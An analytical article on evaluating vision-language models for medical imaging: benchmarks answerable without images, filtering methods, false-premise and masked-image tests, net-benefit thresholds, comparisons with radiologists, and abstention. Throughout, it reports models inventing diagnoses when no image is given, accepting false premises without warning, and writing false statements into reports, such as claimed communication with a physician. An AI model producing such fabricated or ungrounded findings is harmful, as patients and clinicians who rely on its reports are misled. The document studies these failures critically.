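The rate depended heavily on the prompt. It rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the researchers added an instruction, commonly used by evaluators, to base statements on the visual evidence. The companies' own chat applications detected the missing image more often than the programming interfaces did, but this advantage disappeared when the message included a statement that it had one attachment.

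The invented findings also tended to be diseases. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without supplying any image. The prompt included a line that falsely reported one attachment. Taken together, diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, outnumbered "normal" and refusals. A hospital's software could easily send such a line after a failed upload, so it is safer for the software to check that an image is present before calling the model than to rely on the model to detect that it is missing.

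### How much of the score survives

Asadi and colleagues next tested four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six widely used benchmarks, with and without the images. Three benchmarks were medical (VQA-RAD for radiology, MicroVQA for microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM for general medicine) and three were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their ordinary accuracy. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, and the medical ones were generally at the upper end.

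Correcting for random guessing lowers these figures. On MicroVQA, which has five options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of the 1,042 questions correctly with images and 43.8% (456 questions) without them. It therefore kept 71% of its accuracy without images, but only 57% after subtracting from both scores the 20% expected from random guessing.

The paper also states that, for every model and benchmark, the score without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Its counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, that model scored 32.1% without images and gained another 36.7 points with them. On all three benchmarks for which the paper gives counts, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images and the lowest without, so models differ in how much of their score they get without images.

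To test how well a model could score using only text, the researchers trained a small language model that cannot process images, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. They used 100,000 questions and answers from the public part of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays left out. On questions held back from training, the model beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described what the X-ray supposedly showed.

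The comparison is unfair to the radiologists, who had not studied 100,000 questions by the same authors. It also doesn't show that the frontier models passed the test in this way. But since a program can outscore the radiologists without seeing any X-rays, a high score on this test doesn't establish that a model reads X-rays well.

Benchmark developers often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they used when prompted this way than when asked the same questions with no mention of the missing image. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. The usual check therefore probably misses some guessable questions. MMMU-Pro was built by removing questions that text-only models could solve, yet the three models with published counts still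 scored between 45% and 50% on it without images.

It is less clear why the instruction lowers the score. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model has two ways of working, and that it uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it answers as if an image were there. They tested one model and did not examine its internal workings, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Removing the questions that models can guess

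The researchers' remedy, B-Clean, filters an existing benchmark for a particular group of models:

1. Run every model in the group on every question without the image.
2. Delete each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any public training set, and delete whatever else it can answer.
4. Test all the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

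Asadi and colleagues skipped the optional step and still deleted about three quarters of each benchmark. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after the deletion.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
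| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro stayed first throughout. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, but after cleaning they were only about five questions apart on the first and ten on the second, differences that chance could easily produce. GPT-5.1's loss of its eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is more informative than the new order.

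The number of deleted questions overstates how many are flawed. If three models guess at random and independently on questions with five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so B-Clean would delete about half of a sound benchmark. With yes-or-no questions, it would delete 87.5%.

Which questions remain also depends on which models were tested. Adding a fourth model would remove more of them, and a model released next year may have learned the answers to some of the rest. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute or comparing them with those of a model outside the group.

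B-Clean also distorts scores because it keeps only questions that all the models got wrong without the image. If one of those models repeated its image-blind answers, it would score 0%, well below random guessing. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, where chance is 20%. A model that wasn't used in the filtering would not have this handicap, because some of its image-blind answers would be right. B-Clean is useful for comparing a fixed set of models, but its scores don't estimate how well any of them uses images.

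### What a high image-blind score leaves open

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it gets one. Similarly, if a patient's history and X-ray both point to pneumonia, a doctor could diagnose it from either, but that doesn't show that the doctor ignores X-rays. Asadi and colleagues make the same point about their own results and do not claim that models never use images. The Qwen experiment also measures how easily the test can be guessed without the images.

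A low image-blind score is also ambiguous, because it depends on whether the model may decline. Asadi and colleagues' prompts for the multiple-choice benchmarks required the models to choose an option. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MedVIGIL*, gave newer models a way out. For 300 radiology cases, they offered five options, of which the last was always a refusal or a correction suited to the question. The results look completely different:

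| Model | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 6.3% |

Jiang and colleagues describe GPT-5.5's 5.3% as essentially chance, but chance with five options is 20%. A score so far below that suggests that the model usually picked the refusal, which was the right thing to do without an image. It might still have been able to guess if it had been required to choose an answer. Gemini 3 Flash answered more than a third of the questions correctly without images, so the newer models differ a good deal in how readily they decline.

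In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested six models on image questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions, which clinicians rated as mostly answerable from the text. Comparing models on the *JAMA* questions would therefore mainly show how well they read patient histories.

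The clinicians then selected 175 NEJM questions that should be impossible to answer without the image. Many were little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer.

Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, and GPT-5's score without images fell to exactly 20%. Much of the extra 17.7 points had apparently come from the original set of options, which either hinted at the answer or let the model recognize a question it had seen before. With images, the same change raised GPT-5's score to 90.9%, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out when the model can compare them with the image.

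In their most direct test of whether models use the image, they kept the text of 40 questions but replaced each picture with one that matched a different option, so that a previously wrong option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%.

Gu and colleagues interpret this as reliance on learned pairings of pictures and answers. But the result is also good evidence that GPT-5 used the images. If it had ignored them, it would have repeated its earlier answers, 83.3% of which were now wrong, and scored at most 16.7%. The new pictures may also have been harder, as the researchers acknowledge, and 40 questions is a small sample. GPT-5 seems to have followed the new image about half the time, which is much less often than a hospital would want.

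### When stable answers are a bad sign

The previous section described models whose answers change when someone rewords the question. A model can avoid this fault entirely by ignoring the image. McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, asked LLaVA-Med about pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays, half of which showed it. The model's accuracy was exactly 50% with each of six wordings. The published scores imply that, for each wording, it gave the same answer for all 100 X-rays, although that answer depended on the wording.

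Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, tested five versions of two medical models, MedGemma and LLaVA-Rad, on two collections of chest X-rays. They asked yes-or-no questions in several wordings and recorded whether the answer changed, then asked again without the image. They label an answer "dangerous" if it stays the same under every rewording and when the image is removed.

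Across the ten combinations of model and collection, the share of dangerous answers tended to be higher when fewer answers changed (correlation −0.89). On PadChest, LLaVA-Rad changed 1.5% of its answers, and 98.5% of its answers were dangerous. The basic version of MedGemma changed 81.7%, and 9.1% were dangerous. Training MedGemma to be consistent made its answers steadier but less dependent on the image. On MIMIC-CXR, the share of changed answers fell from 42.9% to 4.1%, while the dangerous share rose from 25.5% to 78.6%.

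Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. An answer that changes under rewording can't be classed as dangerous, so the two shares can never add up to more than 100%. A fairer test compares the rate of changed answers with the share of all answers that stay the same when the image is removed, whether or not they are stable under rewording. The published counts then give a correlation of about −0.83, but this falls to about −0.5 without the two extreme cases, and the ten points come from only two model families.

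Calling an answer "dangerous" also overstates what the test can show when the question is yes-or-no. A model that read every PadChest image perfectly, but answered "yes" whenever the image was missing, would give the same answer with and without the image 81% of the time. All of those answers would count as dangerous, even though they were correct and based on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that their test gives an upper bound, and they checked it by substituting random X-rays. Depending on the model and collection, between 78% and 97% of the dangerous answers stayed the same, compared with 26% to 77% of stable answers that had depended on the image. The models therefore do seem to ignore the X-ray for many of their answers, though for fewer than the label implies.

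Such answers are hard to spot by other means. On PadChest, 99.6% of one MedGemma version's dangerous answers were correct, mostly because "yes" is usually the correct answer in that dataset. The models also gave dangerous answers with high confidence. A hospital that selected for accuracy, stability and confidence could therefore choose the model that relies least on its patients' X-rays.

### False premises and hidden evidence

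Jiang and colleagues tested whether models detect conflicts between the question and the image. In one case, an X-ray showed a collapsed lung at the top right, but the question was about the size of the collapse at the top left. GPT-4o chose a size instead of the correct option, which pointed out the mistake. Jiang and colleagues call this a silent failure because the reader gets a fluent answer and no warning.

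They also altered the images. Radiologists had drawn a box around the region that each answer depended on. In the masked version, software filled the box with plain grey, so the correct option was to report insufficient evidence. Another version mirrored the image from left to right. A radiologist from a different institution, who had not helped build the test, answered the same questions as the 16 models. The table shows five of the models.

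| | Ordinary questions correct | False premises accepted | Masked images correctly declined | Mirrored images correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3% | 5.8% | 86.5% | 90.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7% | 22.0% | 41.7% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0% | 22.3% | 13.5% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 36.8% | 49.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0% | 37.2% | 28.1% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.3% | 62.8% | 7.3% | 34.0% |

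Among the models, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate of silent failure and Qwen3.5-9B had the highest. The rate was higher where more was at stake. For Claude Opus 4.7, it was 4.2% on questions such as identifying the type of scan and 28.4% on findings that need urgent treatment. The radiologist also did worse on the urgent findings, with a rate of 12.2%.

The masked images produced the widest gap between the radiologist and the models. GPT-5.5, the best of the 16 models on these images, still gave a definite answer about half the time when the relevant part of the image was covered. In a smaller trial with 80 cases, Jiang and colleagues covered the region in three steps. GPT-5.5 declined to answer in 2.5% of cases with the full image, 25.0% when two thirds of the region was grey and 58.8% when all of it was. This gradual rise is good evidence that the model was using the region at least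 some of the time.

The masked score can mislead on its own, because a program that always declined to answer would get 100%. GPT-5.4-nano declined on 39.1% of masked images, almost as often as Claude Opus 4.7, but it answered only 31.7% of ordinary questions correctly. The mirrored score is even harder to interpret. Mirroring changes the correct answer only when the question depends on left and right, and the overall figure includes many questions that don't.

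The results for radiologists come from one person. The models had to answer with a single letter, with their reasoning modes switched off where possible, so they might do better in normal use. A model can also depend on the image and still accept a false premise, which tests that only remove the image would not detect. GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary questions fell sharply without the image, yet it accepted 53.0% of the false premises.

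### Three tests for a model under consideration

A hospital can run the following checks on a few hundred of its own cases, which are less likely than public ones to have been in the training data.

A hospital can test whether a model uses the image by asking every question with and without it, letting the model decline to answer. The results should include both scores, the chance score and the share of questions declined. A third run, without images and with an answer required, shows how guessable the questions are. If the score on this run is close to the score with images, the questions can't show whether the model reads images, and the hospital needs better questions.

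One way to test whether a model uses the image is to pair each X-ray that shows a finding with a similar one that doesn't, ask the same question about both, and give credit only when both answers are right. A model that always answers "yes" would have 50% accuracy on the individual images but would get no pairs right. The text is identical for both images, so the model can't use it to work out which one shows the finding.

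One way to test whether a model uses the image is to cover the part that the answer depends on and count how often the model declines to answer. The tester then covers an area of the same size elsewhere in the image, where the original answer still holds. A model that declines only when the key part is covered is using the evidence, while one that declines in both cases may be reacting to the covering itself.

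## When an imperfect model is worth using

Even a model that passes all of these tests will sometimes be wrong, as will the radiologist who would otherwise read the X-ray. The model is worth using if patients do better with it than under the arrangement it replaces, which may be a specialist, a junior doctor on a night shift or no reader at all. That comparison has to include missed findings, false alarms, any other mistakes in the reports and the time staff spend checking them.

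### What an error costs

The seriousness of an error depends partly on how much harm it does if nobody corrects it, which severity scores such as CRIMSON are meant to measure. It also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. A false alarm that leads to a second X-ray takes an hour of the patient's time and exposes them to a little radiation, while a patient sent to surgery by a false alarm may lose an organ.

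Some errors are easier to notice than others. Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, tested a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* describes one draft in which the model correctly identified a broken collarbone that the radiologist's report had omitted. The draft also reported a collapsed lung that none of the three reference radiologists saw, and it mentioned a CT scan although the model had received only an X-ray. Anyone who knows that the patient has had no CT scan can delete that sentence, but ruling out the collapsed lung requires a careful look at the image. A missed finding is even harder to notice, because nothing in the report prompts anyone to look for it.

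The people who choose a system often aren't the ones harmed by its errors. A hospital that uses a model to replace the person who reads scans at night saves a salary, while a patient whose tumour is missed loses months of treatment. If the hospital counts only its own costs, it will accept too many misses.

### When acting becomes worthwhile

Suppose a doctor suspects a condition and has to decide whether to act, for instance by ordering a CT scan. Let H be the harm of acting on a patient who doesn't have the condition, which is the harm of a false alarm. Let M be the harm of a miss, meaning how much worse off a patient with the condition is than if the doctor had acted. If the probability of the condition is q, acting has an expected harm of (1 − q) × H and not acting has an expected harm of q × M. Acting is better when

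q × M > (1 − q) × H.

The two sides are equal at the threshold probability

p = H / (H + M).

*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives the same threshold from the loss caused by treating a healthy person and the profit from treating an ill one.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) shows how a doctor might choose a threshold. Men with raised levels of PSA, a blood marker, may have an aggressive prostate cancer, and a biopsy can find it. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold p of 10%. For that doctor, missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since p / (1 − p) = H / M = 1/9.

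Reasonable people will choose different thresholds. In the same example, a younger patient with school-age children may want a biopsy even at a low risk, while an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures may want to wait. Vickers and colleagues consider any threshold above 20% unreasonable for this biopsy, so they compare methods over a range of thresholds up to that point. They warn against the common mistake of recommending thresholds to patients because a model does well at them. The threshold has to be based on the harms and chosen before anyone looks at the model's results.

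The threshold also depends on what the doctor can do for the patient. Suppose a drug reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients a side effect that is just as serious. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug reduced the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%.

### Net benefit

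Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used the threshold to put detections and false alarms on one scale. If TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of patients, then

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p / (1 − p).

The last factor is the fraction of a detection that one false alarm cancels. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven cases per 100 patients with no false alarms. Two natural comparisons are acting on nobody, which has a net benefit of 0, and acting on everybody.

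The hypothetical chest X-ray system from the first section found 180 of 200 collapsed lungs among 10,000 patients and raised 490 false alarms. The table shows its net benefit at four thresholds.

| Threshold p | Harm of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act on the system's "yes" | Act on everybody | Act on nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 times | 0.0180 | 0.0190 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 times | 0.0154 | −0.0316 | 0 |
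| 30% | 2.3 times | −0.0030 | −0.4000 | 0 |
| 50% | equal | −0.0310 | −0.9600 | 0 |

At a threshold of 5%, every 19 false alarms cancel one detection, so the 490 false alarms cancel about 26 of the 180 detections. The system is then as good as one that finds 154 collapsed lungs and raises no false alarms. At 30%, the same false alarms cancel 210 detections, more than the system made, so the hospital would do better to ignore it.

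The break-even point equals the system's positive predictive value, 26.9%, because acting on patients with a "yes" is worthwhile only if the threshold is below the share of them who have a collapsed lung. The system also stops being useful if the threshold is below 0.2%, the share of patients with a "no" who have a collapsed lung (20 in 9,330). The doctor should then act on these patients too, so the system's answers would make no difference to what anyone did. The system is therefore useful for actions with a threshold between 0.2% and 26.9%.

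A second look at the X-ray takes only a few minutes, so the probability above which it is worthwhile probably falls within this range, and the system would be useful for deciding when to take one. Inserting a chest drain can injure the patient. If a drain is worthwhile only when the probability of a collapsed lung is above 30%, a hospital that inserted one after every "yes" would do more harm than good. On the ward where 20% of patients have a collapsed lung, the useful range runs from 2.6% to 81.8%, which includes 30%, so inserting a drain after every "yes" would have a positive net benefit there. Taking a second look first might still be better than inserting a drain on the system's answer alone.

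Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, so it corresponds to a threshold of 50%, the last row of the table. The system is 3.1 percentage points less accurate than a program that always answers "no", which matches its net benefit of −0.031 in that row.

Existing practice may also be to act on everybody. Urologists routinely offer a biopsy to all men with a raised PSA, so a new test would mainly spare some of them the procedure. In the guide's invented data, using a prediction model at a 10% threshold is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any aggressive cancers.

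Running and checking a system also imposes a burden that the basic formula omits. To estimate it, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect version of the test to find one case. If the answer is 200, the X-ray system's net benefit at a 5% threshold falls by 1/200, or 0.005, from 0.0154 to 0.0104. If the answer is fewer than about 65, the net benefit becomes negative.

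Whether an imperfect model is worth using can depend on how long its output takes to check. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies and found mixed effects. In one study, AI assistance reduced the time to read a brain MRI scan from 61 to 53 seconds. In another, radiologists needed 18.3 seconds to edit a model-drafted concluding summary of a report, compared with 12.2 seconds for the radiologist baseline.

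The calculation has limits when the output is free text. A report covers many findings, each with its own threshold, so a hospital needs a separate net benefit for each important one. The hospital can also lower a task-specific detector's cut-off to catch more cases, but a vision-language model that answers only "yes" or "no" has a fixed balance of misses and false alarms for a given prompt. The hospital's main choice is then what to use the answers for. In *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, Millard and Flach (2025) compare decision curves with a related method called cost curves, and likewise argue that an evaluation has to reflect the context in which people will use a model.

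### How the reports compare with those of radiologists

Hong and colleagues trained their model on 8.8 million chest X-rays and reports from 42 hospitals. Four radiologists judged reports on 2,145 other X-rays. They would have signed 70.5% of the model's reports without changes, compared with 73.3% of radiologists' reports and 29.6% of reports by GPT-4Vision, an older general model from OpenAI.

According to Huang and colleagues' review, the study's raters recorded missed findings in 18.5% of their assessments of the model's reports and 17.8% of those of the radiologists' reports. They recorded false findings in 11.3% of assessments for the model and 9.7% for the radiologists.

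Some of the published counts behind these percentages are misprinted. The abstract by Hong and colleagues gives the model's acceptance rate as 6,047 of 8,680, but the total should be 8,580 (four ratings of each of 2,145 X-rays), which yields the reported 70.5%. The review's text gives 1,527 of 8,580 for the 11.3%, but that fraction is 17.8%. Its summary table gives 971 of 8,580, which is 11.3%. The percentages are therefore probably right, but the figures for missed and false findings appear only in the review, not in the original abstract.

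The model's reports did slightly worse on all of these measures but better on some others. The raters ranked the model's report first of the three in 60.0% of cases. EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs* gives a median agreement score of 4 out of 5 for the model and 3 for the radiologists. The abstract doesn't mention whether the raters knew who had written each report, and knowing could have biased them in either direction. The 8,580 ratings also come from only 2,145 X-rays, so they are not independent. Huang and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on safety in this field as very low.

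The study shows that radiologists are an imperfect standard. The raters would have refused to sign more than a quarter of their colleagues' reports without changes, although some of their objections may have been about wording.

In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used chest X-rays from 478 emergency patients in Seoul who had fever or breathing problems and a CT scan on the same day. Three chest radiologists rated the original reports and those of five models in random order, without knowing the source. The table gives the share of ratings in each category. A serious miss is one that the rater considered both unacceptable and clinically significant. Invented information means statements that nobody could derive from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan.

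| Source of the report | Serious miss | Acceptable without changes | Invented information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 43.5% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 58.2% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 42.9% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 37.3% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 39.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 25.3% | 11.0% |

The reports from AIRead, a commercial model, were clearly better than the radiologists', while the other four models had more serious misses than the radiologists. Whether AI outperforms radiologists at this task therefore depends on the model. The AIRead result needs confirmation elsewhere, since at least one author is affiliated with its maker, Soombit.ai, and the data come from one hospital.

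The human side of the comparison was also unusual. Trainees wrote about three quarters of the original reports. Board-certified radiologists wrote the rest during a national doctors' strike, when they had to cover emergency shifts on top of their normal work. This probably made the radiologists look worse than usual. But some of them may have seen the CT scan before finishing their reports, which would have made them look better.

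Other studies have also found that models roughly match radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a test of another model in three clinical settings. A panel of chest radiologists accepted more than 85% of the model's reports, about the same share as for reports written by radiologists. The result can depend on which human readers the model is compared with. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department*, Huang, Neill and colleagues (2023) had emergency doctors rate reports on 500 X-rays. They rated a model's reports about as good as those of the hospital's own radiologists, but better written than those of the remote radiology service. A hospital should compare a model with the readers it has during the hours when it would use the model.

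### Where no radiologist is available

Suppose a radiologist would find 190 of the 200 collapsed lungs in the invented example and raise 98 false alarms. At a threshold of 5%, the radiologist's net benefit is 0.0185 and the system's is 0.0154, so the system would be a poor replacement. In a clinic where nobody reads the X-rays or acts on them, the alternative scores 0, and the same system would be a large improvement. But for an action with a threshold of 30%, the system's net benefit is negative, so it would do more harm than good even in that clinic.

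This argument assumes that the system makes errors at the same rate in the clinic as it did in the test. *R.A.I.S.E*, by Adendorff, Lourens and colleagues, describes a two-day event in July 2025 at which about 70 doctors, computer scientists and public health specialists considered whether South African hospitals could use MedGemma to report chest X-rays. MedGemma and several other models did poorly on basic radiology tasks when the participants gave them locally relevant cases. Because of this, the organisers dropped the idea of having a model make diagnoses on its own. The event was an exercise and not a clinical study, and newer models may do better.

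One proposal is for a radiologist to start a model on simple questions, such as whether the exposure of an X-ray is adequate, and move on to harder questions about disease only after it has done well on local cases. This is a sensible way to introduce a model in a hospital that is short of radiologists. It doesn't help a clinic that has none, because a radiologist has to choose the questions, set the thresholds and review the answers. Such a clinic might instead ask a specialist elsewhere to test the model on the clinic's X-rays before using it.

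A model might do worse in a new place for several reasons. *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift* lists differences in equipment, language, reporting style and disease prevalence, and warns that a model's reports can remain fluent while becoming generic and repetitive. Results can vary widely even between two test collections. In one study that Huang and colleagues review, at least half of the raters judged a model's reports at least as good as clinicians' in 77.7% of cases from one collection and 56.1% from another.

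The other assumption is that finding a condition helps the patient. If the nearest hospital that can treat a collapsed lung is a day's journey away, a detection may bring little benefit, while a false alarm sends a healthy person on a two-day round trip. Both effects raise the threshold. A model for tuberculosis might therefore be worth using in a clinic that stocks the drugs and has a laboratory test to confirm the diagnosis, while a model with the same error rates might not be worth using for a condition that needs surgery.

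### What averages leave out

Two readers with the same average score can make very different mistakes. In the study by Lim and colleagues, raters accepted MedGemma's reports without changes almost as often as the radiologists' (42.9% and 43.5%), but a comparison with CT scans showed that the model's mistakes had little in common with the radiologists'.

| Finding | Patients with it | Radiologists: found / false alarms | MedGemma: found / false alarms |
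|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 202 | 87 / 7 | 145 / 69 |
| Cloudy areas in the lungs | 257 | 156 / 33 | 197 / 116 |
| Nodule or mass | 112 | 23 / 11 | 30 / 63 |
| Collapsed lung | 9 | 7 / 1 | 2 / 9 |

MedGemma found more of the common abnormalities but also raised many more false alarms. It missed seven of nine collapsed lungs, the most urgent finding in the table. Nine cases are too few to estimate its sensitivity for collapsed lungs precisely (the confidence interval runs from about 3% to 60%), but a hospital would want to rule out such a weakness before using the model in an emergency department.

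The best reply to this objection is to compare net benefit for each finding separately instead of averaging across findings. MedGemma found 58 more cases of fluid than the radiologists but also raised 62 more false alarms. It therefore has the higher net benefit for any action with a threshold below 58 / (58 + 62), or 48%. The same calculation gives 33% for cloudy areas and 12% for nodules. For collapsed lungs, the radiologists did better at every threshold. A hospital could use MedGemma to prompt a second look for fluid and leave collapsed lungs to the radiologists or a task-specific detector.

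These figures probably favour MedGemma, because CT scans reveal fluid and nodules too small to see on an X-ray. The radiologists may also have left out some findings they considered unimportant, since their reports had a median length of five words, compared with 275 for MedGemma's.

Some of the models' errors are also stranger than people's. For a 26-year-old man with chest pain and a large collapsed lung, MedVersa's report described the collapse correctly but added a false statement about communication with a physician. If a nurse took this to mean that the treating doctor already knew, it could delay urgent treatment. A count of missed and invented findings would not include this error. Evaluators can reduce the problem by reading a sample of complete reports and adding any new kinds of error they find to the count, but they can't estimate the harm from an error they haven't seen. This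 uncertainty is a good reason to start with uses in which any single mistake does little harm.

Another objection is that a fault in one model affects every hospital that uses it. If two readers each miss 10% of collapsed lungs and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. The same model run twice would miss most of the same 10% both times, so a patient who sought a second opinion at another hospital with that model would gain little. A thousand radiologists may have the same average error rate as the model, but they are less likely to all miss the same unusual tumour.

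However, hospitals can detect the pattern left by a shared fault if they pool their cases, and the developer can then correct it everywhere at once, whereas each radiologist's weaknesses have to be found and corrected separately. This works only if somebody compares the model's reports with later diagnoses and the hospitals can stop using the model quickly. Introducing it at a few sites first limits how many patients an undiscovered fault can affect. Adding a second model gives less protection than it might seem, because both models can miss the same findings. In the Seoul study, all five models missed all ten cases of miliary nodules, tiny spots scattered through the lungs. The radiologists missed them too, perhaps because such small spots are hard to see on an X-ray.

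It is also unfair to treat harm to a few patients as cancelled by gains to many others. Net benefit adds patients together as if they were interchangeable and each had the same amount to gain or lose. Suppose current practice misses 100 cancers a year, 90 in a large group of patients and 10 in a small one. With a model that missed 60 in the large group and 20 in the small one, the total would fall to 80, but misses in the small group would double.

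If the hospital can tell the two groups apart, it can use the model only for the large one. The total then falls to 70, so protecting the small group also gives the best overall result. The hospital can find such groups only by measuring errors separately for each, which few studies do. If it can't identify in advance who will be worse off, the case for using the model is stronger, because each patient's expected risk is then lower with the model. Keeping the current practice also leaves some patients with missed cancers, and they have the same claim to consideration as the patients the model would harm, though some people would still object to replacing one set of victims with another.

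Finally, using a model makes it harder to say who is responsible for a mistake. If a radiologist working alone misses a tumour, the patient knows whose judgement to question, but if a model drafted the report, its developer, the hospital that bought the model and the doctor who signed the report can each blame the others. Holding the doctor responsible because they signed is unfair if the hospital gave them too little time to check the draft.

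A hospital should settle who is responsible for a model's errors before it starts using the model. Adendorff and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act classes healthcare AI as high-risk and makes both developers and the organisations that deploy it responsible for safety, transparency and local validation. A contract can also specify who monitors the error rate, who can switch the model off and who compensates patients harmed by its errors. Without such terms, patients bear most of the harm, and a hospital that ignores this when deciding whether to use the model will overestimate how useful it is.

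## How a model can decline the cases it is likely to get wrong

A hospital can use the model's answers that are most likely to be right and send the other cases to a radiologist. Researchers call it abstention when a system declines a case. Abstention can make a mediocre model useful if the model mostly declines cases it would have got wrong.

### Setting a threshold

The usual procedure has four steps:

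1. Obtain a confidence score for each of the model's answers.
2. Run the model on held-out cases, which have known answers and played no part in training it.
3. Choose a threshold at which the error rate on those cases is acceptable.
4. In use, give an answer if its score reaches the threshold and abstain if it doesn't.

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting the two against each other as the threshold rises gives a risk-coverage curve. At full coverage, selective risk equals the ordinary error rate. Risk falls as coverage shrinks if the score is informative, but the curve stays flat if the score is unrelated to correctness, because the system is then declining cases at random.

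*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) measured such a curve for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, using up to 18 still frames from each video, and gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with every answer.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
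| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% | 296 |
| 0.54 | 97.3% | 22.6% | 292 |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 191 |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% | 52 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.71 made the model decline another 105 questions. The published rates imply that the model had answered 53 of these correctly, so about half of the extra work for people would have been unnecessary. The lowest error rate, 1.9%, comes from one mistake in 52 answers, so the true rate could be as high as about 9%.

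The threshold also gives only coarse control over coverage, and no setting would have produced coverage of 40%. The model mostly stated a few round values such as 0.7 and 0.9, so raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 removed only two answers, while raising it to 0.92 removed another 137.

### Where the confidence score comes from

The confidence score that takes the least computation comes from the probability the model computes for each token. For a multiple-choice question, the software reads the probabilities of the option letters, divides each by their sum and takes the largest result as the confidence. This is harder with free text. "Pleural effusion" and "fluid around the lung" mean the same thing but split the probability between them, so each can have a low probability even when the diagnosis has a high one overall. Some companies also don't let customers see token probabilities.

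Another option is to ask the model to give its confidence as a number. This can be done with any model, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it need not match the model's actual error rate.

Software can also ask the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, sampled ten answers per question from text-only models and calculated the semantic entropy. This groups answers that mean the same thing and, with p_c as the share of answers in group c, computes

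semantic entropy = −Σ p_c × ln(p_c).

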